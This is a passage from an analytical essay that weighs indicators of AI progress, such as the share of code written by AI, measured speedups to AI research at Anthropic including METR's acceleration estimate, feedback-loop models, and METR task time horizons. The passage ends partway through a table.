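| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production and traced to Claude |

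Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave the first Google figure on an earnings call, as reported by Fortune (2024). The other two come from Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the company's first and last figures, and a spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) the range for January.

AI's share of code at Google rose from 25% to 50% in about a year, then to 75% in about six months. Growth seems to have accelerated, if Google measured the share the same way each time. For autocomplete tools, Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* defines the share as the AI-suggested characters that engineers accept, divided by the total of accepted and typed characters, excluding pasted text. That definition works badly for agents that write whole files, and Google CEO Sundar Pichai didn't explain how the company counts their output.

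Anthropic counts the lines that its engineers merge into the company's shared codebase. Its leaders have also claimed 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure, for merged lines, is probably an underestimate. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. If Claude had not written a fifth of those lines, that fifth alone would be 1.6 times what the engineer merged in 2024, and staff are unlikely to be typing more than they did then. Anthropic explains that its tracing misses some of Claude's work, and that the remainder includes code generated automatically by other software.

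Shares elsewhere are lower. Microsoft reported a share of about 30% in April 2025, and a study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29% of American Python functions on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects and found traces of AI in only 17% of pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging). Much AI use leaves no trace, so the true share is higher by an unknown amount.

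### Amodei's 90% prediction

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known prediction about this indicator on 10 March 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He said programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure.

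The six months ended in September 2025, and people still disagree about whether he was right, mainly because he didn't specify whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported that the prediction covered "all the code produced", and if so, it was wrong by a wide margin. The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the figures from Microsoft and GitHub are also far below 90%.

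Amodei later said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When his interviewer asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published a little over seven months after the prediction, drew partly on conversations with Anthropic staff. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company, and probably closer to 90% if every useful script counted, including single-use ones.

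The essay concluded that the prediction had failed even for Anthropic, and that it would probably come true after 9 to 15 months instead. Fourteen months after the prediction, Anthropic's published figure for merged lines was "more than 80%". Anthropic's tracing has gaps, so the true figure may have reached 90% by then, but the company hasn't shown that it did.

The measured share of code written by AI can depend as much on the unit counted as on the company studied. Suppose an AI agent writes 900 lines and saves them in a single commit, which is a bundle of related changes, while an engineer fixes four bugs in four commits of 25 lines each. The agent has written 90% of the lines but made 20% of the commits. Counting characters would give another answer, depending on the length of the lines.

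### Why a high share can mean a small speedup

The share compares AI's code with people's code, not with what people would have produced without AI. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day could give 90 of them to an AI and finish early. Or she could write the same 100 lines herself and have the AI add 900 lines of charts and dashboards that she would not otherwise have made. The AI share is 90% in both cases, but her original work became faster only in the first.

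Redwood Research guessed, partly for this reason, that if AI really wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, engineers there would be less than twice as productive. One reader, who would have been surprised by a gain below 4x, objected that engineers are responsible for the quality of what they merge. The two could disagree this much about productivity while agreeing completely about the share.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains how the rest of a job limits the gain. Take a job that used to need one unit of time. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, that part now takes f/s, and the rest still takes 1 − f. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

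speedup = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

| Fraction of all work accelerated (f) | 2x faster | 5x faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.18x | 1.32x | 1.43x |
| 0.5 | 1.33x | 1.67x | 2x |
| 0.8 | 1.67x | 2.8x | 5x |

If coding is 30% of the job, even infinitely fast coding would make the whole job only 1.43 times as fast. Pichai reports that agents and engineers completed one complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have done a year earlier. If such migrations took up 10% of engineers' time, that speedup would make their work as a whole only 1.09 times as fast.

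The share of code written by AI doesn't appear in the formula, so people who agree that it is 90% can still disagree about f. Someone who expects steady scaling can argue that f is still about 0.3, while someone who expects compounding can argue that it is already 0.8 and will rise further as AI takes over reviewing, planning and choosing experiments. Anthropic has found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

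Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If half of a research job was coding and the mix stayed fixed, the amount of code could at most double, because each piece of research would need as much code as before. Anthropic's eightfold increase shows that the mix has changed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, argues that researchers now produce more code because it takes little effort to write and is worth having, and that their output has probably more than doubled as a result.

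He also gives reasons to discount the eightfold figure. In a METR trial from early 2025, completed work contained between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many added lines when developers could use AI. Some of the extra code is barely useful. For instance, people at METR have redone a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check.

### Studies of output

The share of code written by AI can diverge widely from output, as it did at one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business-software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm did not limit staff use of AI tools, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

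By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored. Each active developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 produced in early 2025. Some of that rise may have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the April 2026 level of use.

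Two other methods, which compared adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18% over the months after adoption, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods attribute too much of the rise in early 2026 to general trends at the firm. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so nobody can determine the exact effect. Even the raw 2.09x gain is far below the tenfold gain that a 90% share might seem to imply.

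The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. But the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about flat, which is reassuring, though this measure wouldn't reveal working code that will be hard to maintain later.

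The gap is wider for finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used autocomplete and both kinds of agent in the study produced 17.3 times as many lines of code. Commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%.

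Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of stages, in which people must assemble and check the output of one stage before it is useful in the next. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between that output and human effort at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for extra human work. If people put no more effort into the later stage, unlimited output from the earlier one can raise the result only to

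ceiling = (1 − θ)^(ε/(ε − 1))

Here ε is the elasticity and θ is the percentage gain at the later stage from 1% more output at the earlier one. With ε at 0.25 and θ at 0.5, the ceiling is 1.26x. Amdahl's law gives a higher ceiling, 2x when f is 0.5, because it assumes people can spend the time they save on the remaining work. Kwa's model of Anthropic implies a milder bottleneck, with an elasticity of at least 0.5 between coding and other research work, but this estimate relies on taking the eightfold increase in code at face value.

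The same study found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces it examined, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that companies build for internal use, which includes most of the code behind AI research. The 30% figure is therefore better evidence about the wider software industry than about the feedback loop inside AI companies.

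### How well the share separates the four views

A high share of code written by AI is evidence against the claim that models are useless for real software, but none of the four views makes that claim, not even the missing-ingredient view. Company policy may inflate the share (Coinbase dismissed engineers who wouldn't adopt AI tools), but a firm would struggle to keep merging mostly AI-written code if that code rarely worked.

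The indicator was more useful when the share was low and people disagreed about how fast it would rise. Redwood Research estimated that its own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, or a likelihood ratio slightly above 2 to 1. The share at Anthropic is now near its ceiling, and a further rise would provide almost no evidence because it is consistent with every view. A large, lasting fall would be much more informative, and would be hardest to reconcile with the compounding view.

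### Better versions

A better indicator is the share of AI-written changes that companies merge without human edits, because it measures how much help the AI still needs. Corrective instructions have to count as edits, since an engineer who tells an agent three times to fix its mistake has corrected its work without editing a line herself.

This share could also rise because people stop checking the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by people with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Outside engineers should therefore inspect a random sample of merged changes and follow them for several months to count defects. They should also compare tasks of similar difficulty, since staff give AI harder work as it improves, which can hide the improvement.

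Anthropic already publishes a similar measure. On its most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, so outside checks would make the figure more credible.

Companies could also publish how their technical staff divide their time between writing code, reviewing it and deciding what to build. This would give a direct estimate of how much human work remains, which the share of code written by AI does not measure. Releases per developer would show whether the extra code leads to finished software. The predictions below for the end of 2027 are rough inferences from each view.

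| View | Open-ended changes merged without correction | Human time at AI companies | Releases per developer, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Over 90%, with no more defects | Review and planning shrink as well as coding | 2x or more |
| Steady scaling | 80–90% | Moves from coding to review and planning | 1.4x to 1.8x |
| Missing ingredient | Levels off below 85%, while routine work improves | Stays concentrated on choosing problems and judging results | 1.3x to 1.6x |
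| Slow diffusion | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Close to 1.3x |

Releases separate the views less well than the table might suggest. If one forecaster expects 2x and another 1.5x, and both are about two-thirds sure of being within a factor of 1.35, a typical result favours the forecaster who is right by only 1.6 to 1. The compounding view could also be correct despite a low figure if AI companies were using the extra code for their own research instead of shipping it. Corrections on open-ended work and the division of staff time are closer to what the forecasters disagree about, but only the companies have the records to measure them.

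## Measured speedups to AI research

No near-term indicator is closer to what the forecasters disagree about than how much AI is speeding up AI progress. The compounding view depends on this speedup, while people who hold the other views doubt that it is happening or expect it to stay small. Revenue can grow sixfold and AI can write nearly all of a company's code without settling the disagreement, but a large and growing speedup would be hard to explain on any view except compounding.

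It is also hard to measure, because most of the evidence is inside a few companies and people use "speedup" to mean several different things. Estimates published in 2026 range from 1.04x to 12x, but many are compatible because they measure different quantities.

### From a faster task to faster progress

Suppose an AI agent cuts a coding task from ten hours to one. The table shows how that tenfold speedup would affect AI progress as a whole, using assumptions chosen for illustration.

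| What gets faster | Assumption | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task | AI cuts ten hours to one | 10x |
| An engineer's work | Coding was 60% of the job | 2.2x |
| A laboratory's research output | Labour and experiment compute matter equally | 1.5x |
| AI progress | Half comes from research, half from more training compute | 1.2x |

The engineer's figure follows from Amdahl's law, since the other 40% of her job takes as long as before.

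The laboratory's figure is lower because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. An experiment that occupies 1,000 chips for a week does so whether a person or an AI wrote the code. If the staff work twice as fast and the company has no more chips, they either wait longer for their turn or run smaller, less informative experiments. A simple way to represent this is

research output = uplift^α · compute^(1−α)

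Uplift here covers all the work of the research staff, compute is the computing power available for experiments relative to before, and α is the weight given to labour. If α is 0.5 and compute is unchanged, research output grows as the square root of uplift, so a fourfold uplift only doubles output.

Nobody knows the right value of α. AI can save computing power by catching bugs before a large run, which makes the limit less severe. But AI agents also need chips, and the formula treats labour as able to replace compute indefinitely, which may be too optimistic. If at some point no amount of thinking can make up for a missing experiment, research output has a ceiling.

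AI progress speeds up by even less, because companies also improve their models by training them with more computing power, and faster research doesn't directly supply more chips.

Under these assumptions, for progress to go 1.7 times as fast, research has to go 2.4 times as fast, which requires employees to be nearly 6 times as productive. This is why Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a 1.7x acceleration of progress is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

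### Timing developers

METR ran the best-known experiment on coding tasks in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Tasks with AI instead took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), a speedup factor of 0.84. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

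In METR's follow-up, reported in February (METR 2026), developers from the original trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. These are speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x, and neither was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

METR doesn't trust these results. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and AI probably helps those developers most. A pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 may also have changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several agents at once, so the time they recorded for each task was unreliable. METR thinks the true speedup in early 2026 was probably larger than in 2025.

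The refusals will become a bigger problem as AI gets more useful, so trials with volunteers are unlikely to measure uplift well in 2027. An AI company could avoid this problem by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before everyone else. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only uplift, not how much faster the company's models were improving.

### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheaper and give much higher estimates. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the engineers could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mostly the tedious ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, Anthropic reported a median coding speedup of 2x among heavy users and a mean above 3x.

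In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was 4x, The Decoder reports. Anthropic thinks the real figure is somewhat lower. By October, staff using the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

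Taken at face value, a rise from 4x in March to 12x in October means that uplift above 1x doubled about every 3.7 months. The October figure also reaches the 12x threshold in the example question for spring 2027, half a year early. It wouldn't resolve that question, because it came from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

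Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models, and METR (2026) had already objected that the results provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing could have influenced the answers. People also find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions, as the developers in the 2025 trial showed.

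In METR's survey of AI use at work (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI, but only a 1.4x to 2x increase in the value of their work, depending on the question. Speed should overstate value, because people can spend the time they save on things that hardly matter. When asked the same question about value for different dates, respondents estimated an increase of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. They therefore expected much slower growth over the next year than they recalled from the previous one. Their estimate for March 2025 also looks too high compared with the result of the trial from the same period, although the trial involved different people and only one kind of work.

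Uplift can also be inferred from what staff produce instead of from what they report. Kwa estimated this way that researchers' output at Anthropic has more than doubled, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. One reader of Kwa's note described work in which AI lets people test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. If AI research is like that, Anthropic's extra code is worth less than the estimate assumes.

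### Research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so some of the rise could come from a newer model applying a looser standard for what counts as leading.

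Like the share of code written by AI, the index measures who does the work, not how much sooner it is finished. Claude could lead a quarter of all projects and barely speed up progress if those were the easy ones. This seems partly true, since Anthropic reported in June that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was still far behind them in choosing goals.

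Extrapolating the index is also risky, because two readings can't show which curve it follows. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation perhaps by the end of that year. An S-shaped curve through 1% in February and 26% in August would instead pass 50% in about October 2026.

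### METR's estimate for Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR tried to measure the speed of AI progress directly. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, internal surveys and forecasts, and about 15 interviews with key staff. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

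The most important public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Steady progress appears as a straight line on this index, so METR could compare the slopes before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

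The result depends on which models the analyst includes and how the analyst fits the lines. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range across METR's alternative analyses.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI, including the newest unreleased models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| With models from other companies included | 1.4x |
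| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x (1.3x or 3x would not surprise it) |

Most of the difference between 1.7x and 1.9x comes from newer internal models. METR's data included three that finished training between July and October. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos generation, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

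That argument was reasonable in the spring. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, which was rising by about 13.6 points a year, so it was roughly five months ahead of schedule. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, landed back near the old line. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations for the jump:

- Anthropic had been behind on the index and was catching up, or a single result was misleading.
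- The company had made an unusually large increase in training compute, which it couldn't keep repeating.
- Models were learning general skills for working as agents, which would also speed up later progress on agent benchmarks.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that a feedback loop was beginning.

Todd doubted the feedback loop at the time. METR's evidence has since made two of the alternatives less likely. Several later models fit the steeper line, so it isn't just one odd result, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that they can't account for how long it has lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.)

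The explanation that Anthropic was catching up is harder to dismiss. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look impressive. The 1.4x estimate also fits this explanation. However, Anthropic's data included its own unreleased models but presumably not those of its rivals, so combining data across companies may hide the rivals' recent progress.

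The line could also steepen for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that three of four capability measures had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models first appeared in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they can't fully explain a further acceleration after October 2025. But they show that one new technique can speed up progress for a while with little help from automated research.

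METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. The public can do little to check this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that readers must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team had some disagreements about the size of the acceleration.

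Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

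A company about to sell shares may have had reasons to welcome evidence of rapid progress. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its researchers also seem to have started out thinking that a large acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power.

The estimate could still be too high or too low. AECI measures tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to messier work. But some growth rates may have risen again very recently, and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

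### How far METR and Anthropic disagree

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speedup from AI was significant but below 2x. In September, the company again reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. METR's estimate is close to Anthropic's, though many people thought the two contradicted each other.

METR's 2x includes every cause of the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of it, AI's contribution is about 1.7x on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8), the figure Lifland and colleagues use, or 1.8x as 80% of the extra speed. Both are below 2x, so METR's central estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement. But the same logarithmic adjustment turns METR's 1.3x and 3x into 1.2x and 2.4x, so a doubling due to AI remains possible.

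The two estimates also apply to different dates. Anthropic's August report covered models available on 15 July, while METR's estimate is for October and uses models that finished training later. If progress was accelerating throughout this period, the later estimate should be higher.

Anthropic was less certain about the speedup in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the August report whose central estimate was just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". For someone forecasting AGI, 1.97x and 2.03x are effectively the same result, and they fall on different sides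 of a threshold only because Anthropic set it at 2x.

The threshold matters to Anthropic because its safety policy requires stronger precautions once AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy requires that overall progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that automated research plausibly be the reason. On this reading, AI doesn't need to account for the whole factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's share prospectus stated only that the company "may imminently meet" it. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it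 plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### How much the estimate favours compounding

The estimate surprised even people who expected compounding. With its most bullish author's inputs, the AI Futures Project's August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Lifland and colleagues say an acceleration of this size is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and they moved their dates considerably earlier as a result.

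A result that someone thought 4% likely can still support her view if her opponents thought it even less likely. If a steady scaler had given it 1%, the likelihood ratio would be at most 4 to 1 in favour of compounding, and smaller in practice because the result is uncertain. A true figure of 1.2x, for example, would hardly surprise anyone.

Some of the evidence was also expected. In late 2025, Redwood Research forecast that AI would be speeding up research engineering at the leading companies by around 2x in early 2027. That forecast was about engineers' work, so it implied a much smaller acceleration of AI progress than METR found. But anyone who agreed with it already expected AI to be giving researchers substantial help by now.

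METR's interviewees said that AI had sped up research mainly by assisting researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. Steady scalers could therefore accept METR's estimate as a one-off gain from very good tools, while people who expect compounding would reply that the feedback loop begins with assistance.

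### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Once AI is speeding up research, two forces pull in opposite directions. Better AI makes research faster, but the easiest improvements come first, so each further one takes more work. Suppose that each doubling of the efficiency of AI software multiplies research speed by 2^a and the difficulty of the next doubling by 2^b. The time per doubling then changes by a factor of

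2^(b − a)

If a is larger than b, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips. With a at 1, b at 0.5 and a first doubling that takes six months, the next three take about 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months. With a at 0.1 instead, the next two take about 7.9 and 10.4 months, so progress slows.

In reality progress wouldn't slow that much, because companies keep adding staff and computing power. If those additions alone speed up research by n doublings a year, software can improve at a constant rate g once research speed grows exactly as fast as difficulty:

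n + a · g = b · g, so g = n/(b − a)

Without help from AI, a is zero and the rate is n/b. Dividing one rate by the other gives the lasting speedup from a loop that is too weak to run away:

lasting speedup = b/(b − a)

If the feedback loop is half as strong as it would need to be to cause an explosion (a is half of b), software progress becomes permanently twice as fast. Steady scaling is therefore compatible with a substantial speedup, as long as the speedup levels off.

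In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam claims that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means the ratio of a to b, the lasting speedup to software progress would be only 1.1x to 1.25x. METR's later estimate of a 1.7x overall acceleration is hard to reconcile with such a weak loop. With half of progress coming from software, it implies that software is improving 2.4 times as fast. If that lasted, a would be about 58% of b, and the loop would need to be only 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself.

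But METR's estimate covers a short period. When companies first give researchers a much better tool, progress can speed up temporarily, then slow as the easiest improvements run out. A few months at 1.7x therefore don't refute Naam's claim, but 1.7x or more through most of 2027 would make it very hard to defend.

Supporters of compounding also expect a to rise. The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research overall, and this limit weakens as AI moves from writing code to running experiments and then to choosing them. Automating the last human tasks adds the most speed, because once AI has made everything else almost instant, halving the human share of the work doubles the speed of research.

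Opponents reply that computing power will become the limit once labour is plentiful. Companies also have to train a new model to benefit from a better algorithm, which takes time however quickly an AI found the algorithm. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

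Cotra finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues get a similar figure from a simple model by Tom Davidson, which also assumes that software improvements alone can sustain the feedback loop. Neither calculation is evidence for that assumption, and testing it would take repeated measurements. Lifland and colleagues also run their model with an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.2x for May 2026, rising to 1.7x in November. That rise could be the start of a runaway feedback loop or a one-off gain spread over six months.

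### Predictions for the end of 2027

The table gives rough inferences from each view about how much AI will be speeding up progress, relative to the period before October 2025. The uplift column assumes, as in the worked example, that labour and compute are equally important and that half of progress comes from research.

| View | Speed of AI progress due to AI | Uplift to research staff | Change during 2027 |
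|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | 3x or more | 25x or more | Keeps rising |
| Steady scaling | 1.3x to 2x | 3x to 9x | Levels off |
| Missing ingredient | 1.2x to 1.7x | 2x to 6x | Falls back once present methods stall |
| Slow diffusion | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

The 12x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October is already above the steady-scaling range. In the worked example, it would make progress about 2.2 times as fast, which is somewhat more than the speedup METR attributes to AI. Either staff exaggeration or experiment compute mattering more than the example assumes would explain the difference, so these self-reports can't rule out steady scaling.

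The most useful public measurement would be a repeat, in late 2027, of METR's assessment with the same baseline and index. Suppose a forecaster who expects compounding predicts a 3.5x speedup, one who expects steady scaling predicts 1.7x, and each is about two-thirds sure of being within a factor of 1.35. If the new assessment is as uncertain as METR's overall judgement in 2026 (treating 1.3x to 3x as a two-thirds range), a typical result would favour the correct view by about 2.7 to 1. If its error were only as large as the statistical error in the AECI estimate, the ratio would be nearly 10 to 1. The best threshold for a yes-or-no question is 2.4x, the geometric mean of the two predictions.

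Approaching that precision requires better evidence about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Companies could let an evaluator publish each internal model's index score, the month it finished training and the growth in training compute up to that point. This would show how fast a company was progressing without revealing its techniques, which McCandlish wants to keep from competitors. Randomising early access to new models would then help separate AI's contribution from those of hiring and new ideas.

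Two or three assessments during 2027 would be better than one in December because they could show whether the speedup is growing, as the compounding view predicts, or levelling off, perhaps at a level as high as 2x, as the steady-scaling view predicts. Other leading companies should also take part, because a single company's acceleration may partly reflect catching up with its rivals. If a company deliberately slows its research, as Anthropic's chief executive has urged the whole industry to do, the evaluator should report the affected months along with the estimate.

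## Task time horizons and benchmark scores

METR could estimate the speed of research at Anthropic only because the company opened its records, whereas testing what a model can do requires only access to the model. The most closely watched result of these tests is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It became the most used input to forecasting models of when AGI will arrive.

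### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a second or so to machine-learning problems that can occupy an expert for eight hours. They gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

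P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time people need, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h · 4^(−1/k)

The two horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That makes k about 0.6. The curve is therefore shallow enough that the model still has more than a 20% chance of completing a task eight times as long as its 50% horizon.

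METR's human completion times come from people who are new to the material. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these people to a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the project could be much faster. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models process images poorly.

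Critics doubt that the tasks resemble real jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalize mistakes. He also considers the sample of human testers too small and too biased. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to using human time to measure difficulty at all. One of METR's tasks, matching payments across time zones and currencies, took experts almost 24 hours on average. A model can read the task's 3,000-word specification in moments, so the task may be easier for a machine than that figure suggests.

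### From a horizon to a date

Forecasters wanted this measure because ordinary benchmarks quickly become obsolete. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon master each test, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts easy and hard tests on one scale, so METR could draw a single trend line from GPT-2 to today's models. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street investors now study the chart as closely as AI researchers do.

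Forecasters can also convert the trend into a date, much as they can with uplift. They count the doublings between today's horizon and the one they think AGI, or some earlier milestone, requires, and multiply by the doubling time. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 was 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach a work year (2,000 hours) in 28 months. Raising the threshold to ten work years adds 13 months. The AI Futures Project once called time horizons the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, but it now gives more weight to uplift.

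### Constant or shrinking doubling times

Steady scalers expect the time horizon's doubling time to stay roughly constant, while people who expect compounding think it will shrink. The table below illustrates the difference and is not a forecast. Both columns start with a time horizon of 16 hours and a first doubling that takes four months. The doubling time then stays constant in the first column and falls by 10% with each doubling in the second.

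| Months from start | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
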